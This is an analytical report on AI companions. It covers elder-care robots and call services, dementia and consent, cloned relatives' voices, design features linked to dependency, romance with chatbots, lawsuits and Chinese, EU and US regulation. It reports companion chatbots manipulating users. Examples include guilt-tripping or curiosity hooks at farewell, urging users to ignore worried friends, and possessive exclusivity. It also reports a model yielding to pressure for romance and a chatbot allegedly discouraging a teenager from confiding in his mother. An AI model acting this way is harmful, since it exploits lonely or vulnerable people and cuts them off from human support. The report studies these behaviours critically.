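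That pressure is growing. *Can AI robots replace family?* (Inquirer, 2026) reports that a South Korean presidential committee has warned the country could be short of 990,000 care workers by 2043. The country's public housing corporation cited limited budgets and staff when it decided to extend automated care calls nationwide, according to *LH to Expand Nationwide AI Care Call Service for Elderly Residents* (The Asia Business Daily).

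### What the programmes report

- New York State's Office for the Aging gives older people ElliQ, the tabletop robot. It has placed about 750 of roughly 900 devices, and active users interact with ElliQ about 37 times a day, for 23 minutes in all, according to Hoodline (2026). Its best-known result comes from a press release by the agency and the manufacturer, NYSOFA and Intuition Robotics' *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023).
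- Hyodol's manufacturer says about 14,500 of its dolls are in use in South Korea. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, studied 278 users in areas with few doctors.
- CareCall, from the South Korean internet company Naver, phones tens of thousands of older people for two to five minutes at a time, according to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026). Yonsei University researchers estimated its social value in Naver's *네이버 케어콜 사회적가치 측정* (2026). Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*, studied 80 people with dementia who received the calls.
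- South Jeolla province gave 100 talking robot dogs to older tenants in the city of Mokpo under a 2025 government pilot. It is now extending the scheme to nearby islands, as Kim (2026), in *AI robot dogs show clear results in easing depression among elderly*, reports.

| Programme | Evaluator | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliQ | State agency and manufacturer | Users' own reports | "95% reduction in loneliness" |
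| Hyodol | Hospital researchers, with the manufacturer's support | Same people about six months earlier | Depression fell from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 15, loneliness from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale of 20 to 80 |
| CareCall | Yonsei University | 43 similar districts without the calls | Emergency visits by over-60s fell 9.2% |
| CareCall, people with dementia | Hospital researchers and Naver staff | Same people 31 weeks earlier | Median depression score fell from 8.5 to 6.0 out of 15 |
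| Robot dogs | The province | Same people before the scheme | Depression score fell from 7.3 to 2.7 |

The ElliQ figure is the least informative. It could mean that loneliness scores fell by 95% or that 95% of users felt less lonely. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) described the data as unpublished. Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, adds that the figure covers people who used ElliQ for at least 30 days, so it leaves out anyone who gave up sooner.

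Before-and-after studies can't separate the device's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Jung and colleagues first surveyed participants in winter, when they began receiving both the doll and home care, and again between July and November. Warmer weather and visits from carers could explain much of the improvement. The 14 people clinicians had diagnosed with significant depression did not clearly improve. *Socially Assistive Humanoid Robots* (2022), an earlier study of 180 Hyodol users, found that depression eased after three months but that the benefit was gone by six.

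The Mokpo results look too good. The province says 32 of 33 people at risk of depression returned to normal, a recovery rate few depression treatments come close to. Some users may have given the answers they thought officials wanted.

The Yonsei comparison has a better design, but its main result is hard to believe. The 9.2% fall covers everyone over 60 in the districts, yet the calls reached so few of them that the researchers credit CareCall with preventing only about 48 emergency visits a year. Something else probably differed between the districts. The evaluation also reports fewer lonely deaths, in which someone dies alone and lies undiscovered, but that finding comes from comparing two provinces with two others.

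Randomised trials are scarce. Murayama and Takase, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo to a small talking robot or no robot. After four weeks, loneliness had fallen by 3.1 points more in the robot group, on a scale of 20 to 80. But human operators wrote the robot's conversational replies, so the trial mainly shows that kind messages from people can help even when a robot reads them out. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials that measured loneliness, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a very large benefit or a large harm.

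Before robots could hold a conversation, researchers often tested Paro, a robot seal that responds to touch, with people who had dementia. Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* reviewed 34 trials of care robots, including Paro, and concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use. A trial from Seoul National University should be more informative about today's systems. In ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), 400 people received either their usual care or the same care plus two AI calls a week for 12 weeks.

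### Extra company or fewer carers?

Supporters argue that any company is better than none. A 79-year-old Hyodol user told AFP that she had gone so long without talking that her mouth "almost felt stale". These systems can also detect emergencies between visits. When CareCall rang Chung Yun-hee, 77, she was too ill to say much. The system alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for a hernia. ElliQ phoned a neighbour when a widow in New York fell, according to Fortune (2023).

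Critics reply that services and families will use the device as a reason to visit less often. Oh Sun-hwa, a nurse who recommends Hyodol and has seen it ease depression, shares this worry about families. Chung's rescue also depended on staff. Social workers monitor all of CareCall's conversations, partly because the system makes mistakes. It once told a resident who was short of money that it would send bags of rice, and it can't always tell a figure of speech about dying from a crisis.

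Of the evaluations in the table, only Yonsei's seems to have measured what happened to staff visits. It counts fewer visits as a benefit, because staff can do other work instead, but the saving so far is tiny. It values the staff time saved on visits at 13.4 million won, about 0.1% of the 14.4 billion won of social value that it attributes to the calls at the agencies surveyed. At the hourly wage it uses for phone work, that is about 750 hours across all the agencies. (About three-quarters of the 14.4 billion won comes from treating every detected risk of suicide or lonely death as a death prevented.)

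Devices can also add to carers' work. Care workers in one Seoul district said that maintaining Hyodol dolls had increased their workload but was worth the effort, according to a Rest of World article quoted in Slap My Bot's *Bury me with my Hyodol*. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* reports that the burden on caregivers did not fall significantly in a pilot of smart speakers and automated calls.

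Caregivers who get no answer can visit in person, so replacing their calls with automated ones could also cut off some of the people who most need contact. *An Exploratory Study on User Satisfaction and Discontinuation Factors* (2025) found that socially isolated people in South Chungcheong province were more likely to stop using an AI call service. In *Who is left behind?*, Choi, Khor and colleagues (2026) found that people with lower incomes or more functional limitations may struggle to engage with such calls, though the calls may suit depressed people who live alone.

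The Seoul trial can't settle the argument about substitution, because everyone in it keeps their usual care. A ministry could get a better answer by comparing districts that adopt the devices with similar districts that don't, as the Yonsei researchers did for emergency visits. It should count the hours staff spend face to face with each client over several years, and ask clients how often relatives visit. If staff hours hold steady, the devices are adding company. If they fall, a randomised trial should compare the device with a carer before more districts replace one with the other.

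Clients may benefit when software takes over some of a caregiver's tasks, such as asking whether they have taken their tablets, if the caregiver uses the time saved for longer visits. A council could fund devices on condition that visiting hours per client do not fall.

### When a person with dementia thinks the doll is alive

People can treat a device affectionately without mistaking it for a person. Hyodol users knit clothes for their dolls and tuck them in at night, and some people have invited CareCall to lunch knowing that it could not come. But someone with dementia may believe that the doll is a child living with her, which makes its words matter more. When its owner comes home, Hyodol says, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day," and asks her to take it along next time. If she believes a child has been waiting for her, she may stop going out.

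Even users without dementia can feel drawn home to their devices. One man with a history of schizophrenia told The Korea Herald that conversations at his senior centre rarely last, so he wants to hurry back to his robot. Another man began taking walks because his doll kept reminding him to go outside. The same kind of device can therefore lead people to go out more or less, depending partly on what it encourages.

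Hyodol's head, Kim Ji-hee, says the company made the doll seem dependent because many older Koreans spent their lives providing for their families and feel empty when nobody needs them. This is a serious reason, and the British Columbia trial also suggested that people benefit from giving support as well as receiving it. But the doll's need is invented, and it can make the owner feel unkind for going out. The doll could instead ask her to bring home a story about someone she met, which would give her a role without the guilt.

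Consent is difficult because dementia gradually impairs the ability to give it. When a person in Kang and colleagues' study lived alone but had a main caregiver, such as an adult child, the researchers asked the caregiver for consent. If no caregiver was available, staff checked that the person understood the study and asked them directly. Yet 59 of the 63 people with a severity rating had the mildest grade of dementia in the study, so many could probably have decided for themselves. Guilt about rarely visiting can also bias a daughter's judgment of whether her mother needs a robot.

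Staff should ask the person herself whether she wants the device while she can still understand the question, and take it away later if it makes her anxious. They need not correct her every time she calls it her grandson, since repeated corrections could upset her for no benefit. But the device should never claim to be alive, especially if she asks. Both the Tokyo and Seoul trials excluded people whose cognitive impairment would have made taking part difficult, so they provide little evidence of how she would respond.

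### Voices of absent or dead relatives

A South Korean advertising agency and a hospital have developed A.I.ways Call, an app that imitates relatives' voices for people with early dementia. In a pilot, anxious remarks fell by 70% and relatives felt less stress from repeated phone calls, according to Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*. The app tells users it is an AI, but one of the positive responses in the pilot was "I feel reassured because you're here". Someone who says this may not have taken in the disclosure.

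The service does send relatives a summary and encourage them to call back, so a simulated conversation can lead to a real one. But a dead husband can't call back. If his widow has forgotten that he died, hearing his voice on the phone may lead her to wait for him, and she may have to learn of his death again. Hearing copies of familiar voices also gets people used to trusting a voice on the phone, which makes them easier for fraudsters to deceive.

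China's draft rules of December 2025 would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives or others with specific relationships to them, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final measures drop this ban, according to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026). They encourage companies to expand companionship for older people, and require companies to guide older users towards healthy use, warn them prominently about risks and respond promptly to requests for help.

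The draft ban may have been too broad, since it could have covered an invented grandchild like Hyodol as well as a copy of a dead husband. But the final measures don't distinguish between these cases either. A narrower rule could permit invented characters, allow a living relative's voice only if the relative and the older person both agree, and prohibit imitations of the dead for anyone who may not remember the death.

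### When the funding ends

Public pilots often end on a fixed date, whether or not users have become attached. Jin Deok-soon received a Hyodol doll for a three-month trial at her welfare centre and could not bear to return it. Another user said he "felt so empty" when his doll was away for a month for repairs. Services that hand out a doll designed to win affection should expect such distress, which shows attachment but not necessarily dependency.

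China's final measures require companies to notify users before they end a service, or to announce the closure promptly if they can't, but notice is of little use to someone who forgets it. Before a pilot starts, a council should decide who will pay for the device afterwards and whether people can keep it. If the device has to be removed, staff could phase it out and visit more often in the following weeks.

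### Children in care

The programmes above serve older people, so their results can't justify giving AI companions to children in care. A child who has lost contact with her parents may be especially drawn to a simulated parent, but she still needs lasting relationships with adults. China's final measures ban virtual relatives and partners for all minors and require a guardian's consent for children under 14 to use other companion services.

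A guardian's consent protects a child less when the guardian is the authority that wants to buy the service. The Chinese measures also let guardians receive safety alerts and an overview of a child's use, which is sensible in most families. But if a girl tells a chatbot that her foster carer hits her, the alert has to go to someone other than the carer.

A general-purpose assistant could still help her with a limited task, such as working out what she wants to say at a meeting with her social worker. If she moves between homes, she should be able to keep her account, because she may already have lost most other familiar things.

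## Which design features create emotional or romantic dependency?

Companion apps often try to keep people from leaving a conversation, and this works for a minute or so. It is much less certain that this or any other single feature makes people dependent over months. People who fall in love with an AI mostly attribute their feelings to its constant availability and approval, which are harder to prohibit than messages that make users feel guilty for leaving.

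### Guilt and pleading at goodbye

People often say goodbye to chatbots, which gives the app a chance to respond before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps and, after four exchanges, say something like "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each one was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37% across those five apps. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none.

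They then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
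|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Curiosity hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint: the companion grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claimed need: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

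(Some replies used more than one tactic. The neutral goodbye was worded differently in the second experiment.)

People who got the curiosity hook sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.2 after a neutral goodbye. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase, which sounds more dramatic than it is because the baseline was close to zero.

Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, while the other replies tended to provoke angry or corrective messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

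Of the five companions, the one that claimed to need the user kept people for the shortest time and put many of them off the app. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, perhaps because few people feel responsible for a chatbot after only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues say appeals to guilt might work better after much longer or more intimate conversations, but their experiments did not test that.

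The curiosity hook is a harder problem for regulators. It kept people longest, did not make them want to quit, and contains no emotional claim that a rule could prohibit. A summary of De Freitas's later talk, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that people are less curious when they notice the manipulation, so teaching users to recognise it might help.

None of this shows dependency, because each person received only one reply from a chatbot they had just started using. A student who gets a hook every night might go to bed later and later, or might learn to ignore it.

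### Other features that may deepen dependency

*Claims to miss or need the user* can also come in the middle or at the start of a conversation, like the Hyodol doll's complaint that it waited all day. They can make time away feel like neglect. The Kirk trial can't show how much these claims contribute to attachment, because it varied many relationship-seeking behaviours together.

With *unprompted messages*, the app starts conversations. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, cues can trigger wanting even when a person expects little pleasure. A "thinking of you" notification could plausibly act as such a cue, but the Kirk trial could not test this. Contacting people first is not always bad, as CareCall's check-up calls to older people show.

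Rewards for daily use, such as points or streaks, give people a reason to return when they have nothing to say. Someone with a 90-day streak may open the app on day 91 just to avoid losing it. A therapy app could instead reward completed exercises, which at least might help the user.

*Discouraging outside help* is probably the most dangerous feature on this list, because friends and relatives may be the first to notice that something is wrong. Common Sense Media's testers found companions that told them not to listen to worried friends. A single test conversation shows that a product can do this, but not how often it does or how many users take the advice.

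*Exclusivity* means that a companion presents itself as the only one who understands the user, or acts jealous of other people. Users who create characters can introduce this trait, as can the company. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed a 21-year-old woman whose Character.AI boyfriend was possessive because another user had based him on a character in a book she did not know. She began chatting with him from morning until she fell asleep, and skipped classes to do so. She also said the experience had taught her to avoid possessive men.

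With *intimacy behind a paywall*, the company lets a bond form for free before charging for romance or sex. By then the user is paying to continue a relationship and would lose it by switching to a cheaper app. An adult who pays for erotic role-play from the first day can judge much better whether it is worth the money. Researchers could test whether the timing matters by comparing people who see the price before they become attached with people who see it afterwards.

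### Romantic relationships

Romance with an AI is fairly common among companion app users. Earlier research by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of Americans aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

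Chen and Hiniker's own September 2026 study follows such relationships from beginning to end. They interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI when they were between 18 and 25, and most also shared excerpts from their chats. At least six of the 16 had their relationship with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

Most of these users were lonely, under exam pressure, or lacking family support. Some wanted to explore a fantasy, and a few had seen other people's AI relationships on TikTok or YouTube. One woman who dates only women in real life had only male AI companions, partly to find out what it was like.

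The bond usually deepened because the AI was always available, asked for little and never judged. Participants also liked sharing their problems without burdening a friend. They began telling the AI what they had for breakfast and how their days went, and some planned a future with it. One woman role-played a pregnancy so that her companion would have a child for company when she was away. Many felt ashamed and hid the relationship.

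The features listed above played a fairly small part in these accounts. People may not notice manipulation, and 16 volunteers can't represent everyone. But if constant availability and approval are enough to sustain a romance, a company could remove every guilt-tripping message and still have users who fall in love.

Sometimes the user pushes for romance and the AI resists. DeepSeek told one 18-year-old that she should love someone in the real world. She kept telling it how she felt and how much its refusals hurt, and after three or four days it agreed to be her partner. This resembles the sycophancy that researchers found in longer conversations.

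Most participants thought the relationship had been good for them overall. Their accounts include specific benefits:

- A woman with depression and anxiety took her medication more regularly because her companion encouraged her.
- A man who had autistic meltdowns between therapy appointments used his companions to calm down, usually in about 20 minutes.
- A woman learned to tell people when she was upset instead of waiting until she exploded.

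Others described drawbacks, sometimes alongside the benefits. A 21-year-old woman said her companion had made her more patient with angry people but worse at comforting others. She called the relationship an addiction and was trying to end it. Another woman had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Four of the 16 wondered or believed that they might one day share a reality with their companion, for instance after death.

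Outsiders should take the positive accounts seriously, because the people giving them know how they felt before and after. But feeling better is not always a reliable sign of being well. One man stopped both his anxiety medication and his therapy and credited his AI companion with the improvement. He may be right, but nobody with medical training seems to have checked.

Whether reliance looks like dependency also depends on when it is judged. One student gave up video games and calls with friends so that she could text her companion every night during her exams. Anyone who interviewed her that month would have seen the companion displacing other parts of her life. She later ended the relationship because it lacked depth, started college more confident and made many friends, and she now calls it "a trial run". Two other participants stopped when they no longer needed the support, after their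 exams or heartbreak had passed, which is strong evidence against dependency.

Seven of the 16 people broke up with their AI companion, and five of those seven went back. One of them said that being without the companion felt "like taking drugs".

### When a companion changes or disappears

A company can change a companion's personality overnight or shut it down. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, users lost a service, character or model entirely. In others, the company placed new limits on romantic conversation, shortened chat histories or replaced the underlying model.

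Half of the 30 changes were at least partly for safety or legal reasons. Replika removed erotic role-play under regulatory pressure, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a teenager's death. A rule meant to protect users from unhealthy attachment can therefore distress those already attached.

For 19 of the events, Do and colleagues analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used software that classifies posts by the feelings they express, and allowed for trends in unrelated Reddit communities. After an average event, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, of stress by 6% and of suicidal thoughts by 12%. If 20 in every 1,000 posts expressed anxiety before an event, about 22 would afterwards.

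Changes that cut off part of the relationship had worse effects than changes that left it intact, including a further 46% rise in the odds of suicidal expression. When companies gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations or keep using an old model for a while, the odds of loneliness rose by a further 49%. Companies offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases and gave no adequate warning in 20.

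These estimates are imprecise, and they describe posts rather than people. Upset users may post more than usual after a change, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's mental health had worsened. The researchers also left out most changes that drew no complaints, so the typical product update is probably less upsetting than these figures suggest.

The best-known case is OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or companion, while others missed a tool they relied on for work. OpenAI soon restored paying users' access to the old model, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Do and colleagues, an analysis of the protests found that people also cared about having a choice. Someone who isn't dependent on the model may still be angry that a company made the decision for her.

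### Does grief show dependency?

People grieve for loving parents and also for partners who treated them badly, so grief shows that a bond mattered to someone but not whether it was good for them. The widower and the student from the beginning might grieve equally.

OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering version of GPT-4o a few months before users protested the loss of the model. Those users may have missed real help, flattery, or both, and we can't tell which from the strength of their grief.

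People's behavior before the loss is more informative. A user who had been sleeping well and seeing friends was probably not dependent, however much she cried when the service closed. How people fare afterward is also informative. Stress on Reddit tended to ease over the two weeks after a change, which is consistent with many people adjusting, though that trend is uncertain. Someone who still can't work or sleep six months later needs help, whether or not we call the bond a dependency.

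Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, try to separate reliance from harm in the same way. They studied 114 conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated, leaving out role play. About 63% contained at least one possible sign of overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or trusting the AI's judgement over one's own, but only 10.5% contained visible evidence of harm to the user or their relationships.

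The gap probably makes the reliance look more harmless than it was, because a transcript contains only what someone chose to type. A man might never tell Replika that he has stopped calling his brother. Still, a company that treated every sign of reliance as dependency would intervene in many conversations where nothing was wrong.

### What the lawsuits allege

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a child's death. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in 2024, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, formed a strong bond with a Character.AI character, came to see it as a romantic partner and withdrew from his life offline. He died by suicide. In her complaint, she says the character urged him to come home to it shortly before his death. If so, at least two of the listed features were present, romance and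 a claim to need the user.

In May 2025 a judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the product was defective or whether it contributed to Sewell's death.

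The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and constant validation led their son to confide in it, and that it discouraged him from telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and present itself as the better confidant in another. In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

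These complaints help identify which features to study, but they are poor evidence of which ones cause harm. Lawyers select the most damaging messages from months of conversation, and the features appear together. Even a verdict for the family would not show whether a child would have lived if the chatbot had been just as available but had never claimed to love him.

### The motive to keep people talking

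Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. Longer conversations let a company show more adverts, while subscription income depends on people renewing, and someone who would grieve for a companion is unlikely to cancel. Kentucky's attorney general has accused Character.AI of putting engagement ahead of children's wellbeing when designing its characters.

However, the business model does not fully explain how often apps use manipulative farewells. Chai carried adverts and sold premium features, yet it had the lowest rate among the five apps that used them. Flourish, the only one of the six apps that used none, was also the only one that sold no premium extras. That is consistent with the business model playing a role, but one app is too few to prove it.

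Long conversations also cost the company money, because it pays for computing each time the AI replies. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) identifies this as a pressure on companion apps in general. A subscriber who rarely chats is more profitable than one who chats all night, so a company that charges a monthly fee has a reason to encourage attachment but less reason to encourage endless use.

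Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company was still losing a lot of money after making its product worse for users.

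According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Adults' accounts and chat histories will go to the new owner, but those of under-18s will not. A court hearing on the sales is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

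The company has asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such sales are common in bankruptcy. Anyone with an unresolved claim would normally have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, so the new owner might never be held responsible for features the old one designed.

### How a harmful feature can arise by accident

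De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the manipulative farewells came from instructions, training or something else. The farewells could have arisen without anyone writing "make the user feel guilty", because models learn from novels and films in which lovers beg each other to stay. On some apps, users also write the characters themselves.

Training on engagement could then make the behaviour more common:

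1. A model answers thousands of farewells in slightly different ways. Some replies are plain goodbyes, and a few happen to include a hook.
2. The company records how many messages each user sends afterwards. In the experiment, the average was 0.2 after a plain goodbye and 3.6 after a hook.
3. The company trains the model to produce more replies like those that led to longer conversations.
4. The next version uses more hooks, although no employee has asked for them or perhaps even read one.

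In 2023 Sarah Wang, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a former Character.AI board member, praised this kind of loop, writing that companies able to connect "user engagement back into their underlying model" would be among the biggest winners, Futurism reports. Her remark shows what investors hoped for but does not show that Character.AI's farewells arose this way.

An accident of this kind can still count as engineered dependency if the company could have foreseen it. Such accidents have been easier to foresee since the farewell study appeared in 2025. A company can also check its own product by simulating 200 goodbyes and reading the replies.

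## How laws separate support from engineered dependency

Few laws define when a user has become dependent on a chatbot. Most regulate something easier to check, such as the user's age, what the chatbot says or how long a conversation lasts. China goes furthest by forbidding companies to induce emotional dependence in users of any age. European and American rules on dependency mostly protect minors. In the American states that regulate companion chatbots, adults are usually entitled only to a notice that they are talking to a machine and, if they mention suicide, a referral to a crisis service.

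### China's ban on inducing dependence

China issued its Interim Measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to a translation by Geopolitechs, they cover "continuous emotional interaction services" that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Emotional interaction includes care, companionship and support. Article 2 exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve continuous emotional interaction.

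Under that condition, a general-purpose assistant that explains tax rules is exempt. If one of its users confides in it every night, whether it is still exempt depends on whether "continuous" describes the service a company offers or the way a person uses it. Article 2 does not define the word. The December 2025 draft was broader and applied to almost any AI that combined human-like traits with emotional interaction.

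Article 8 forbids companies from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming users' real relationships. The translation doesn't make clear whether a company breaks the rule by doing any one of these or only by doing all three. Under the second reading, a company could make users emotionally dependent as long as it didn't harm their real relationships.

Article 10 also prohibits companies from making dependence, or the replacement of social contact, a goal of the service. Article 8 is probably more useful to a regulator because it applies even when a company has no such goal, and training can produce manipulative farewells without one.

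The measures also set more specific duties:

- If a user shows signs of overdependence, the company must remind them prominently, for example in a pop-up window, that an AI generates the replies.
- After two hours of continuous use, the company must draw the user's attention to the time.
- When a user asks to leave, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly. It may not keep the user there by carrying on the conversation.
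- If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must offer comfort and encourage them to seek help. If they clearly express an intention to harm themselves, the company must assist them and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact.

The rule against obstructing an exit is the best of these because it can cover tactics that a rule against guilt-tripping would miss, such as the curiosity hook from the farewell experiments. Regulators will still have to decide whether "I think I'll log off now" counts as a request to leave.

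The reminders are weaker, since experiments by Cheng and colleagues found that knowing advice came from an AI did not protect people from flattery. A student who talks to a companion in three 90-minute sessions a day would also never reach the two-hour limit.

Most chatbots can't contact anyone in an emergency, but one that can may contact the wrong person. A woman who tells a chatbot that her husband's violence has made her suicidal may have listed him as her emergency contact. The draft also required human staff to take over the conversation in extreme cases, but the final measures do not.

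The final version is stricter for minors than the draft. It added a ban on virtual relatives and partners for them, where the draft had relied more on parental consent and warnings. Adults may still have a virtual partner, as long as the company does not induce dependence.

Companies must submit a security assessment when they launch such a service and when it passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Among other things, they must assess users' ages and how long they use the service. App stores must check that companies have done this. Penalties include fines, suspension of the service and limits on new registrations.

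Even so, the line may be too vague for companies to apply, which would help explain why the two biggest AI apps removed user-built personas even for adults.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The EU still had no specific legal framework for AI companions in May 2026, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote for the European Parliament's research service. The closest rule in force is Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans AI from using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only when the AI materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

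Article 5 protects adults as well as children, but it is hard to apply to companion apps. A chatbot's plea not to leave may keep a user talking for another minute, which is not significant harm. If harm builds up over months, a regulator would have to connect it to a particular technique. Article 5 also doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability, though a court might treat it as a social situation.

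*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that the act clearly recognise the psychological damage of dependency, without requiring proof of physical harm. Goutbeek (2026), of the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, also considers existing EU law insufficient and looks to a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 10 would ban businesses from designing online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This would extend a similar ban in the Digital Services Act, which covers only online platforms, to any business with an online interface. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Punto Informatico's *Digital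 Fairness Act* reports that the proposal's bans also cover AI chatbots.

For adults, the proposed Article 10 could matter more than the AI Act because it does not require significant harm. A single message pleading with a user not to leave might violate it if regulators treat a chatbot's replies as part of the interface. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

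### "Likely to create emotional dependencies"

The EU's most direct rule on dependency is also still a proposal. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, covers minors' use of digital services and AI systems. Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

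The phrase applies only when a chatbot simulates a relationship in a way that makes dependency likely, so comforting a child and some simulated friendship are allowed. Because dependency only has to be likely, nobody has to wait for a child to come to harm. Dependency itself counts as the harm, so a regulator would not have to prove further damage, which the AI Act does require.

Politicians have described the rule more broadly than its wording supports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. But Article 14 would let a company keep a friendly character if it had good reason to think the character would not make children dependent.

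Companies would have to assess this risk before launch, which is difficult because the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the friendly behaviour. This gap seems less serious because the rule covers a system's behaviour whatever caused it.

Companies would have to keep monitoring the risks after launch, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt. This gap is more worrying because a companion app needs few employees to reach many teenagers, and dependency may take months to appear.

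Article 14 also limits how chatbots reach children. A social network, video platform or game could not switch one on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

The proposal would generally bar children under 13 from having accounts on certain social media, but it would let them use AI companions if parents enable and control access. The European Parliament had called for stricter limits, with a minimum age of 16 for both social media and companions, or 13 with parental consent (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

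Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, doubts that parents can do what the Commission expects of them. She draws on a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. About 16% of that age group regularly used AI companions. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to guide their children.

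The same survey supports the decision to cover both kinds of product. 59% of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, and 45% of those who used general-purpose AI said the same.

### What twelve American states require

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey and colleagues. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the rest take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure that detects talk of suicide or self-harm and refers the user to help.

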